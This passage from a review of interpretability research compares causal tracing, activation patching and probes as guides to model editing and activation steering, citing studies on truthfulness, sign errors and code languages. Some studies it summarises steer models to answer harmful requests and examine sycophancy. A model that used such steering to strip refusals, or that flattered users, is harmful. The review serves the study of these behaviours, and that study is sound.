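$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(\text{Sweden}) - p_{\text{original}}(\text{Sweden})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(\text{Sweden})}$$

Both are 0 when the intervention does nothing and 1 when it works completely.

At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

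Those percentages make tracing look worse than it is. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so nearly every edit at those layers succeeded and there was little variation for tracing to predict. Failures at the last layer probably account for most of the 94.7%.

The follow-up experiments by Hase and colleagues are better evidence. They added three other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In some of these combinations the choice of layer explained as little as 21% of the variance, so tracing could have explained much more, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer to a noised prompt, a task that has little practical use but closely resembles tracing itself.

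They suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact, and an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing finds where the model carries the information in an ordinary run, which may not be the best place to change the output.

Tracing results may also be too unstable to guide editing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". This is only one fact, but an edit has to hold under every wording, and tracing found a different layer for each of these three.

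A more recent test, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), had mixed results in two models that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing scores and editing success correlated at 0.98 across the layers of LLaDA. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing kept working in layers where the tracing scores had fallen. These correlations describe how the two measures vary from layer to layer, so even 0.98 doesn't show that tracing can pick the best layer for a particular fact.

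### Choosing heads from whole answers

All of that concerned whole layers and one-word facts. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, ran a much larger comparison with attention heads and long answers. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse" followed by the same question. The model answers both. For each attention head, GCM then runs the prose prompt with that head's activations copied from the verse run, and calculates

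$$IE = \log p(\text{verse answer} \mid \text{prose prompt, patched}) - \log p(\text{prose answer} \mid \text{prose prompt, patched})$$

Each answer has up to 128 tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. This measures the behaviour over the whole answer, whereas the sycophancy experiments used the single word "Apologies" to represent it.

Suppose that without any patch the log-probabilities are −200 for the poem and −60 for the prose, a difference of −140. If patching head A changes them to −180 and −62, its score is −118. If patching head B changes them to −195 and −60, its score is −135. Head A ranks higher because patching it raises the difference by 22, compared with 5 for head B. The formula doesn't subtract the unpatched difference, but this doesn't affect the ranking because the unpatched difference is the same for every head.

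Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested three tasks, with 50 pairs of prompts for each:

- **Refusal.** The pairs were requests like "Instructions to plant a flower" and "Instructions to plant a bomb", and the aim was to make the model refuse the harmless one.
- **Sycophancy.** The user shared a haiku and wrote either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku". The aim was to get criticism of a haiku that the user loved.
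- **Verse.** The aim was to get a poem when the prompt asked for prose.

The researchers tested Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B. They ranked heads by activation patching, attribution patching, the effect of setting each head to zero, and the accuracy of a probe. They also chose heads at random. They then made one of three edits at the chosen heads. The first added a difference-in-means vector. The second, mean steering, replaced the activation with its average over the contrasting prompts. The third used representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which trains a small edit to produce the desired answers.

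For each combination, they tried 12 head counts, from 1% of the heads to all of them, and 10 steering strengths. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for showing the intended behaviour, for relevance and for fluency.

The overall average success rate was 0.40 with heads chosen by activation patching, 0.34 with heads chosen by probes and 0.27 with random heads. Attribution patching also reached 0.40, with much less computation. Heads chosen by zeroing did no better than random ones, at 0.26, so steering the heads a model needs for a behaviour is evidently not always a good way to increase that behaviour. *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, a 2025 workshop version, had instead reported in its abstract that all the causal rankings beat the baselines.

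Splitting the averages by type of edit shows where the choice of heads made the most difference:

| Edit | Patching | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Mean steering | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ReFT | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also counted how often at least one of the causal rankings did significantly better than a baseline. They made 18 comparisons for each edit, across three models, three tasks and two baselines. At least one causal ranking did significantly better in 94% of them with difference-in-means vectors, 78% with mean steering and 44% with ReFT. Activation patching did significantly better than random heads in all nine comparisons with each of the two untrained edits, difference-in-means and mean steering, and in five of nine with ReFT.

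The significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat the 120 settings in each grid as independent, although settings that differ only in strength use the same heads and all settings use the same 50 prompts. Those prompts were also used to rank the heads, which gives patching a small advantage over random selection.

### Averages and best settings

An average over 120 settings includes many that nobody would use, such as very weak steering or steering strong enough to ruin the text. A developer would tune the settings and keep the best one. This table shows both figures for difference-in-means vectors, with the best setting limited to at most 10% of the heads:

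| Model and task | Patching, average | Random, average | Patching, best | Random, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, verse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, refusal | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| SOLAR, refusal | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| SOLAR, sycophancy | 0.79 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOLAR, verse | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

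The heads that patching selects have a higher average than random heads in every row, but after tuning, random heads do about as well or better in five of the seven. Only SOLAR's refusals and poems clearly needed the selected heads. Each rate comes from 50 prompts, so the best of a hundred settings is partly luck, and small differences in the last two columns mean little.

Patching did give good results with fewer heads than random selection. On Qwen's refusals, the best result with 5% of the heads was 0.90 for patching and 0.68 for random selection. Random selection matched patching only with 10% of the heads. This difference matters to someone who wants to disturb as little of the model as possible.

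Steering every head at once often worked too. It succeeded on 94% of Qwen's prompts for both refusal and verse without any tuning of the strength. For refusals in SOLAR, it scored 0.90 at the right strength, compared with 0.64 for steering at most the best 10% of heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues accept that localization may not be strictly necessary for control, but they found that steering all heads sometimes made answers less fluent or less relevant.

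Another problem with the sycophancy result is that, with the best settings, steering worked on only 10% to 30% of new prompts, compared with 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse. The new sycophancy prompts came from experts who stated an opinion in their field, so they were very different from the haiku prompts.

The low transfer makes sense because the vector is the difference between the activations for "I hate this haiku" and "I love this haiku". Adding it may make the model answer as if the user had disliked the poem. The model would then still be agreeing with the user, but on a different opinion from the one in the prompt. A perfect score on the haiku task is therefore weak evidence that patching found the heads responsible for sycophancy, and random heads also reached that score.

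### Inference-time intervention

The probe-based selection in that comparison comes from an older method, *Inference-Time Intervention*. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) noticed that probes on LLaMA-7B's activations could tell true answers from false ones much more reliably than the model gave true answers. Using the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, they trained one probe for each of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, on head 18 of layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time.

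Their method steers only the heads whose probes were most accurate. If $o_h$ is the output of head $h$, the edit at every new token is

$$o_h \;\to\; o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

where $\theta_h$ is a direction from false answers to true ones, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength. They settled on 48 heads and a strength of 15 for the main comparison, so the edit moves each head's output by 15 standard deviations. That is far outside its normal range.

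A model can get a perfect score for truth by always replying "I have no comment", so the score used here multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions. The gain was smaller on LLaMA-7B itself. When each method could use only 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in the prompt did better than steering (49.5% against 43.5%).

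They ran two useful comparisons on LLaMA-7B, which scored 30.5% without steering:

| Edit | True and informative |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 31.2% |
| Probe's direction at selected heads | 34.8% |
| Difference-in-means at selected heads | 42.3% |
| Steering all heads | 35.4% |

The random direction shows that the vector's content matters. The last row seems to show that restricting the edit to a few heads matters too, but Li and colleagues didn't try the same number of random heads. They also didn't claim to understand what the edit does inside the model.

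### Training the edit at random heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) ran the missing control by repeating the method on Alpaca with 16 selected heads and then with 16 different random sets of 16 heads, computing the vectors in the usual way each time. The selected heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. By the standard used elsewhere in this field, this result would confirm that the 16 selected heads matter for truthfulness.

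They suspected the comparison was unfair. The probe and the steering vector both come from the same activations, so a head with an inaccurate probe will usually have a noisy vector. Steering at random heads might fail because their vectors are noisy, even if better vectors at the same heads would work. To test this, they replaced the difference-in-means vector with the best edit they could find by training.

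They turned the true and false answers into about 6,560 preference pairs and trained with an objective called IPO, which raises the probability of the true answer relative to the false one. The edit at layer $l$ has rank one, meaning that it can add only a single direction to the residual stream, in varying amounts:

$$r^{l+1}_{\text{edited}} = r^{l+1} + \langle a^l, o^l \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W^l_h\, b^l_h$$

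Here $r^{l+1}$ is the unedited residual stream after the layer, $o^l$ is the concatenated outputs of the layer's heads, and $W^l_h$ is the matrix that writes head $h$'s output into the stream. The vectors $a^l$ and $b^l$ are learned. The vector $b^l_h$ acts as the steering vector at head $h$, and Wang and Veitch set it to zero for every head outside the chosen set $S$. The steering strength is $\langle a^l, o^l \rangle$, so it now depends on the input.

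Suppose a layer has two heads whose outputs are single numbers, 2 and 1, and let $a = (0.5, 1)$. The strength is $0.5 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 2$. If only the second head is in $S$ and $b_2 = 3$, the edit adds $2 \times 3 = 6$ to that head's output. If the first head's output rises to 4, the strength becomes 3 and the edit adds 9. Inference-time intervention would add the same amount in both cases.

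With this edit, training only the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the same kind of update on every head in the model. But the random sets, which had mostly failed with ordinary steering vectors, often did just as well, so matching the all-head update is not strong evidence for the selected heads.

Wang and Veitch then tried one head at a time. Of 24 heads they sampled at random, 5 matched the full update, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe. The other 19 fell short, so location still mattered when the edit could use only one head. If the same proportion of all 1,024 heads matched the full update, about 200 would work alone, though a sample of 24 is too small for a precise estimate.

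These results support the earlier warning that successful steering is poor evidence of having found the right components. But the selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still affect how the model ranks given answers. A behaviour can also depend on certain heads in ordinary use even if a trained edit elsewhere in the model can change it.

Edits at the random heads also had access to information from other heads. Wang and Veitch restricted which heads the edit changes, but the edit still reads $a^l$, which covers every head in the layer. In the example above, the edit at the second head used information from the first. An edit at a random head could therefore respond to signals about truthfulness in neighbouring heads that are not in $S$. A stricter test would also set $a^l$ to zero outside the chosen heads, or keep the edit's strength constant.

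### A trained vector of constant strength

*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) comes close to the constant-strength version of that test. It first trained scaling factors on all of a model's heads and selected the heads with the largest factors. It then discarded the factors and trained one fixed vector to add at each selected head. The tasks were multiple-choice TruthfulQA, questions about family relationships, and questions that require reasoning from a made-up change to a fact.

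Averaged over three models and the three tasks, accuracy was 73.4% when steering the heads selected by patching and 69.4% when steering random ones. Choosing heads by the accuracy of their probes, as in inference-time intervention, gave 71.9%. Average accuracy without steering was about 38.5%, so random heads gave 89% of the improvement that selected heads did. The advantage of selected heads over random ones ranged from 11.5 points on TruthfulQA in Llama-2-7B to −1.0 on family relationships in Llama-2-13B.

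Selecting heads poorly could also be worse than picking them at random. When Yin and colleagues trained probes on whole layers and used the heads in the best layers, the average was 67.2%, below the average for random heads. In Llama-2-13B, this choice scored 31.5% on TruthfulQA, while random heads scored 54.3%. Random heads are spread over many layers, and putting the whole edit in one part of the network may have left fewer ways for training to change the answer.

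### Fixed and trained edits

Putting these results side by side suggests that location matters a good deal for cheap, fixed vectors and much less once training can adapt the edit to wherever it is:

| Study | How heads were selected | Edit | Selected heads against random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | Activation patching | Difference-in-means | Better in 9 of 9 comparisons |
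| Wang and Veitch | Probes | Difference-in-means | Clearly better |
| Yin and colleagues | Trained scaling factors | Trained, constant strength | Better by 4 points on average |
| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | Activation patching | ReFT | Better in 5 of 9 comparisons |
| Wang and Veitch | Probes | Trained, varying strength | Often no better |

The rows differ in much more than the edit. Wang and Veitch used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and a single benchmark, while Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used larger models and tasks unrelated to truth. Only one of the three rows uses heads selected by patching. If fixed vectors had appeared only with patching and trained edits only with probes, the table could equally show that patching finds better heads.

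Two of the studies avoid that problem because they changed the edit and kept the rest the same. Wang and Veitch's comparison is the cleaner one, with the same model, questions and random heads. The ReFT comparison is weaker because ReFT worked badly. It had the lowest average success of the three edits, and for verse in SOLAR it failed almost completely at every choice of heads, so no selection could do clearly better than the others there. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also took a vector out of the trained edit and multiplied it by factors of up to 10, which is probably not how the edit works best. Some of the fall from 94% to 44% may come from that rather than from training making location irrelevant.

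At least one study of fixed vectors is also an exception. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered models toward correct reasoning with difference-in-means vectors, and compared random heads with heads whose activations best separated good examples from bad. Across 512 problems, the selected heads had no consistent advantage. But steering didn't reliably improve answers at any location, and reversing the vector did no worse, so selection had hardly any effect to improve.

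The overall pattern probably arises because, with a fixed vector, choosing a head also means choosing the data that the vector comes from. Inference-time intervention adds its edits at a layer's heads directly to the residual stream. Li and colleagues note that the whole edit amounts to one constant vector per layer, which a developer could store in the model's weights as a bias. Later layers receive the same input whichever heads that vector came from. Selecting a head whose probe is accurate therefore helps mainly by supplying a good vector, and training an edit can produce a good vector by other means.

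To test whether the selected heads matter only for computing the steering vector or also for applying it, researchers could compute the vector at those heads, then apply the closest match that random heads in the same layer can produce. If steering still worked, the selected heads would be useful only for computing the vector. None of these studies reports that test.

### Training inside a located region

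Location may still affect what else a trained edit changes. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studies simple agents that ask for clarification when a request is already clear. For example, an agent told to "ship the draft addressed to Sam" asks which draft the user means, even though only one such draft exists. In each of five models, setting the activation along one direction to a chosen value at a particular depth made the agent act correctly in 72% to 100% of these cases. The same edit along random directions changed at most one case in 74.

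They then tried to make the fix permanent by training LoRA adapters on the corrected examples, with or without restricting them to the layers around that depth. In Qwen2.5-3B, training only the located layers met every target they had set in advance, while unrestricted training on the same data missed the target for preserving behaviour that was already right. Three other models showed the opposite result, and in the fifth, Phi-4, the result varied between runs.

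Zavattari and colleagues had also written down a rule for predicting from a model's internal geometry which approach would work best. The rule failed on the first new model they tried. A revised version failed on a later model, and they did not fit a third.

Researchers could find layers where the decision could be steered in all five models, but those locations were a poor guide to where to train. In three of the five, a developer who used them to choose which layers to train would have ended up with a worse model. The test didn't compare the located layers with random ones, so it can't show whether the located layers are special.

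### Harder targets

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues respond that the steering targets have been too easy. A user's opinion of a haiku, or the choice between verse and prose, is a binary distinction that a model probably represents in many places. They expect localization to matter more for finer distinctions and for steering several concepts at once.

Their own data give some support to the idea that choosing the right heads matters more on harder tasks. With difference-in-means vectors, patching's average success was 1.3 times that of random heads on sycophancy, the easiest task, 1.9 times on refusal and 2.6 times on verse, the hardest. But Qwen's best result on verse came from random heads, so a task can be hard on average without needing the right heads. Location also can't fully explain whether steering works, since some correctly located circuits resist steering.

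Many of the values people want from a model are harder than any of these tasks. Steering a model to be honest with users who are wrong should not make it harsh with users who are right, and a vector for achievement should not also strengthen the value of power. One could test the prediction by steering two related values in opposite directions at once, using separate heads for each. If patching finds heads that are specific to one value, the two edits should interfere less at those heads than at random ones, even after training.

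## Whether steering acts through the located circuit

Steering often works at heads that patching didn't select. That leaves open whether a located circuit will respond to steering, and whether successful steering uses the mechanism that normally produces the behaviour. Apart from one study of refusal, the evidence comes from mathematics, code and word puzzles, where the right answer or mechanism is easier to identify.

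### One wrong sign

Language models sometimes get every number in a long calculation right but write one plus or minus sign wrong. Qwen-2.5-72B was asked for the determinant of a four-by-four matrix, which is found by adding and subtracting products of the entries. It answered 323 instead of 83 because it wrote one "−" where it needed "+". *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) uses such errors to test steering. The mistake is a single token with a known right answer, so it is clear what steering should change.

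The researchers collected errors and correct solutions from five open-weight models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were determinants and integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign each time it is applied. They replayed each solution up to the sign in question and measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the opposite sign's. According to the logit lens, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task. For each model, they then picked two or three late MLP layers that added to the lead. "Localized" in this study therefore refers to the layers' depth and their contributions to the output. The researchers did not use activation patching to choose the layers.

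The researchers designed the tests on 1,000 cases. Before scoring the other 2,253, they recorded six predictions for each model, with a pass mark for almost every one. Of the 29 predictions they could score, 23 passed. Four of the six that failed were for Gemma, whose strongest layers in the new cases were not the two chosen in advance.

The steering direction comes from the model's output weights. If $W_U(t)$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $t$, the direction and the edit are

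$$d = W_U(-) - W_U(+), \qquad h \to h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

where $h$ is a layer's output and $\hat{d}$ is $d$, adjusted for the final normalization and scaled to length 1. Suppose the output contains 4 units of $\hat{d}$. A dose of $\alpha = 1$ leaves 0, and $\alpha = 3$ leaves −8. The strongest dose thus replaces a push toward minus with a push toward plus that is twice as large.

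The table shows what this dose did when applied at two layers per model. The flips are for new cases where the model had wrongly solved the problem and written a minus:

| Model | Determinant errors decided late | Determinant signs flipped | Integration signs flipped | Minus signs broken in correct determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42 of 121 | 13 of 14 | 74 of 76 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 39 of 114 | 39 of 56 | 53 of 90 |
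| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 17 of 41 | 15 of 28 | 70 of 93 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 49 of 123 |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 5 of 122 | 3 of 68 | 2 of 137 |

Phi's errors are decided later than any other model's, yet the edit flips almost none of them. Agarwal and colleagues predicted this failure, but the prediction was probably easy because the same edit had already failed on Phi's first batch of cases.

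### Why Phi resists

The edit did move Phi's activations toward the other sign. On determinants it lowered the minus sign's lead by 9.0 logits on average, more than in any other model, while Mistral's lead fell by only 1.0. But Phi's median lead on the first batch of determinant errors was 17.8 logits, compared with 3 or less in Mistral and about 5 to 8 in the others. The edit cut Phi's lead roughly in half, which still left the minus sign ahead. The number of flipped answers therefore depends as much on the model's initial confidence as on its response to steering.

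More layers also contribute in Phi, where about 15 late MLP layers push toward the written sign. The two edited layers supply only a fifth to a quarter of that push, and ablating all 15 lowered the lead by just 1.3 logits. Steering at strength 12 instead of 3 flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors at one layer and 29 of 40 integration errors at another, so the direction does affect Phi's answers.

This redundancy also weakens the claim that Phi's circuit was well located. Ablating Phi's five chosen layers lowered the lead on new determinant errors by 0.2 logits, while ablating five random layers lowered it by 2.7 on average. By the tests used earlier for circuits, the chosen layers weren't necessary. The late-decision figure is high for every model, and just as high for most correct answers, so it couldn't have been used to detect this. The study shows that the depth at which an answer appears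 is a poor guide to steering, but it is weaker evidence about circuits that have passed causal tests.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that this kind of edit should work on layers they call "stamps", which always push toward minus, and meet resistance from "amplifiers", which strengthen whichever sign is already ahead. But Llama has the clearest amplifier of the five models, and its flip rate is the highest on integration and the second highest on determinants. Phi's large leads explain its resistance better than the type of mechanism does.

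### Removing minus signs instead of errors

The last column of the table shows that the edit doesn't specifically target mistakes. In Llama, it changed nearly every correct minus sign in the determinants but none of the 72 correct plus signs. Even of the 42 flips in Llama's wrong determinant solutions, 9 changed a sign that was already right.

Patching supported the same conclusion. When the researchers copied the average activation from correct runs into error runs at Llama's last layer, 27 of 189 signs flipped. But some of those correct runs had written a plus, so the average pushed the model toward plus. When the activations came only from correct runs that had written the same sign as the error, the patch fixed only 8. The layer seems to encode which sign the model is writing, but little about whether that sign is right.

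In three of the models, at least on determinants, the edited layers included the last one in the network. Steering there along the difference between two output vectors is close to changing the two scores directly. The controls don't rule out that the edit worked this way. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 cases, but such a direction hardly affects the relative scores of plus and minus. The same edit had no effect at middle layers, but its size depends on how much of $\hat{d}$ the layer already contains, and those layers contain very little.

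The most useful lesson for steering values is to test an edit on cases where the original behaviour was right, such as agreeing with a user who is correct. The strength of the model's original preference also matters, because an honesty vector could halve a strong preference for lying without changing any answer.

The flip rates don't carry over to values. No single token stands for honesty or benevolence, so researchers can't read a direction for them off the output weights. They usually steer values in the middle of the network, where later layers can still transform the edit or compensate for it. The sign study also scored only the next token. The researchers couldn't check at scale whether a corrected sign led to a correct final answer, which is closer to what we would want to measure for a value.

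### Code models and the size of the search

A study of programming languages used circuits that had been tested more strictly. Code models tend to write Python when a prompt doesn't name a language. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, asked whether a few components produce this preference and whether editing them could make the models write Rust, C# or PHP instead. They used five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Their score is the total probability of tokens that open the target language's syntax minus the total for Python's, so it runs from −1 to 1.

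The search ablated every attention head and MLP block, kept the ones that mattered most, and patched their activations from a target-language prompt into a Python prompt. It then added components one at a time until they reproduced 90% of the full set's effect. A circuit passed if patching it moved the score toward the target language significantly more than patching 30 random sets of components of the same size.

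With a budget of 12 components, only 1 of 15 combinations of base model and language, CodeLlama-7B with Rust, gave a circuit that passed. With a budget of 40, 6 of 15 did, including that one. A researcher who stopped at 12 would have concluded that the preference generally isn't localized.

Patching the circuit made a Python prompt favour the target language in only 2 of 45 settings. Steering at the circuit's components made the most likely next token belong to the target language in 9 of them. The 45 settings are the 15 combinations run with base models at both budgets and with tuned models at 12 components.

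Steering worked in 6 of the 9 settings where the circuit had beaten random components, and in only 3 of the other 36. So circuits that pass this causal test seem to respond to steering more often, unlike the late layers in the sign study. The evidence is limited, because the same models and languages recur across settings and steering adds an average of the differences that patching copies. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that steering will work. CodeLlama's Rust circuit passed, but patching it moved the score by only 0.07, and steering it never changed the next token.

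Three of the nine successes worked at the natural steering strength of 1, but four needed a strength of 4 or more, a range in which the models' output often became repetitive.

The choice of prompts mattered even more than the budget. The main prompts ended where the model had to begin a function, and scores for target-language and Python prompts differed by about 1.6. On ordinary code, scored wherever the example ended, the difference was about 0.01 and no circuit passed, because the model wasn't choosing a language at that point. A search for value circuits could fail in the same way if it scores a token that the value doesn't affect.

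### Tracing a refusal vector through the model

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how steering vectors that already work act through the model to change its answer. They steered three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters toward refusing harmless requests or answering harmful ones. They then patched between steered and unsteered runs of the same prompt, rather than between runs of two different prompts.

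Refusals are many tokens long, so they adapted the method to whole answers:

1. Generate the steered answer, then feed the same text to the model with and without the vector.
2. Find the positions where the two runs would choose different next tokens, and take the logit difference between those tokens.
3. Estimate how much each connection between components contributes to that difference, and average over positions and prompts.

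For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_u^{\text{steered}} - a_u^{\text{unsteered}}) \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \left.\frac{\partial LD}{\partial v}\right|_{\text{strength } i/10}$$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$ and the derivative is with respect to the input of $v$. This is attribution patching with the gradient averaged over ten steering strengths. The average helps with redundancy. For the two redundant heads in the earlier example, ordinary attribution patching scored both heads 0 or both 1, depending on the run. An average taken along the way gives each about a half, and the two scores add up to roughly their true combined effect.

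Between 8% and 11% of the connections after the steering layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the vector's effect on these logit differences. The remaining connections reproduced almost none of it.

In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues compared three kinds of vector: a difference-in-means vector, one trained to predict refusals or compliant answers, and one trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but the circuits found with them overlapped heavily. Usually, about 90% or more of the smaller circuit lay inside the larger one. A circuit found with one vector also carried the effect of the others, while a random circuit twice the size carried less than 10% of it.

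This is good evidence that the three vectors act through the same components. It doesn't show that those components produce refusal without steering, because the study didn't trace an ordinary refusal and compare the circuits. The study also didn't test a vector for an unrelated concept. If a formality vector added at the same layer acted through most of the same connections, the shared circuit would be a general route from that layer to the output.

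### What the vector changes in attention

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the vector acts through the heads' attention weights or through the content they copy. They steered the model while holding one of the two at its unsteered value. They also removed the vector from the input of every MLP block. These are averages over the three models:

| Steered model | Harmful requests answered (steering against refusal) | Harmless requests answered (steering toward refusal) |
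|---|---|---|
| Nothing held fixed | 83% | 2% |
| Attention weights held fixed | 71% | 8% |
| Copied content held fixed | 21% | 68% |
| Vector removed from MLP inputs | 39% | 48% |

Steering works mainly by changing what the attention heads copy, and the MLP blocks also contribute substantially. It depends little on changing where the heads attend.

This is partly because they added the same vector at every token. A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so, leaving normalization aside, the vector's direct contribution to the head's output is the same whatever the weights are. Suppose the vector adds 2 to what a head copies from each of two tokens. The output rises by 2 whether the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 (1.4 + 0.6) or 0.2 and 0.8 (0.4 + 1.6). The contribution of a vector added only at the user's opinion, for example, might depend much more on the weights.

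The copied content was also easier to interpret than the vector itself. In Gemma, the logit lens decoded one of the trained vectors into meaningless tokens, but it decoded the outputs that individual heads produced from that vector into words such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". Evidently, a vector's effect can become readable only after later components have processed it.

### Steering where readouts find nothing

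In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for that mismatch across 12 word tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf used function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. Each vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them.

A task counted as steerable if the vector produced the right answer more than 10% of the time. It counted as decodable if, at some layer of the unsteered model, the logit lens ranked the right token in its top ten more than 10% of the time. Nadaf expected some tasks to be decodable but not steerable. Only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model were, while 10 were steerable but not decodable. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for capitals reached 88% accuracy, and the logit lens never got above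 6%.

The logit lens can miss information that a model stores in another form, so Nadaf also trained small neural networks to read the answers. These found the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, but no readout could detect it in the other 5.

Some of those gaps probably come from the scoring. The steered model's answer counted as right if the correct word appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, while the logit lens result counted only if the correct word was the very next token. Three of the 10 cases come from the task of naming a word's first letter, which a model could pass by repeating the word, since every word contains its first letter. Three of the final 5 involve naming an object's colour. There are so few common colours that a network trained on shuffled answers still had the right one in its top ten at least 88% of the time, so the test had almost no room to detect real information.

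The readouts also came from the model before steering. A model that hasn't been shown the task may not compute its answer, and the vector may start that computation. The finding still suggests that a value may be steerable from a layer where no probe can find it, so successful steering there doesn't show that the layer normally represents the value.

### Editing a variable the model uses

To show that steering changes what a model computes from, researchers need a case where they know how later steps should use the edited value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built one in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a list of moves among four cells while keeping track of an extra bit. The cell depends only on which moves occurred, but the bit also depends on their order. The model wrote down the cell and the bit after every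 move.

The researchers changed the activation at the token where the model had just written the bit, so that it represented the opposite value, and left the text alone. If the text says 1 and the next move flips the bit, an unedited model writes 0, while a model that computes from the edited value of 0 writes 1. If the next move keeps the bit instead, the unedited model writes 1 and the model using the edited value writes 0. A vector that just made "1" more likely would push toward 1 in both cases.

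The model's next bit followed from the edited value 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another. When the same kind of edit was made along random directions, this happened about 2% of the time. Another control took the new activation from a run whose next bit differed from the one the current move required. The model still produced the bit required by the current move in 80% to 90% of cases, so the edit had supplied a value rather than the next bit itself. The same edit had no reliable effect in models trained only on the final answers.

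On the first version of the task, a function vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that the direct edit had used, so the two interventions made mostly different changes to the model even though they had similar effects on its output.

### Vectors far larger than natural changes

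Shih and colleagues then tested two ordinary tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. They used patching to find attention heads that carry information about the task, and averaged those heads' outputs to make a function vector. Each test began with a prompt whose example answers were mixed up, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato" (cat). A matching prompt paired the same words correctly.

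If the vector works by recreating the model's normal state, copying the last token's activation from the correct prompt at the same layer should also work. So should the vector after it has been scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of the effect of patching that token at every later layer too:

| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
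|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. In Qwen, other directions of the same size worked at least as well, including a function vector for a different task. In Llama they worked less well, so a direction can be specific to a task without recreating the model's normal activation.

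The result is limited because Shih and colleagues edited only the last token, at an early layer, and tested one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it. The last token may not collect information about the task from the examples until a later layer, in which case the correct prompt's activation at the edited layer would contain little useful information to copy. The model might also convert the vector into the normal state in later layers. They found no sign of this soon after the edit, since subtracting the vector a few layers later removed its effect.

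They also changed which label stood for which answer. The unedited models adopted the new labels, but the steering effect didn't reverse, and part of it still followed the old label. This test could reveal that a vector for honesty promotes the word "True", even if the vector passes many other tests.

The size of a steering vector matters in value steering because researchers usually choose the strength that gives the best output. For example, inference-time intervention shifted the activations of each selected head by 15 standard deviations. Few studies of values compare the size of the vector with how much the activations change when a model expresses the value without steering.

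### Testing the mechanism for honesty and other values

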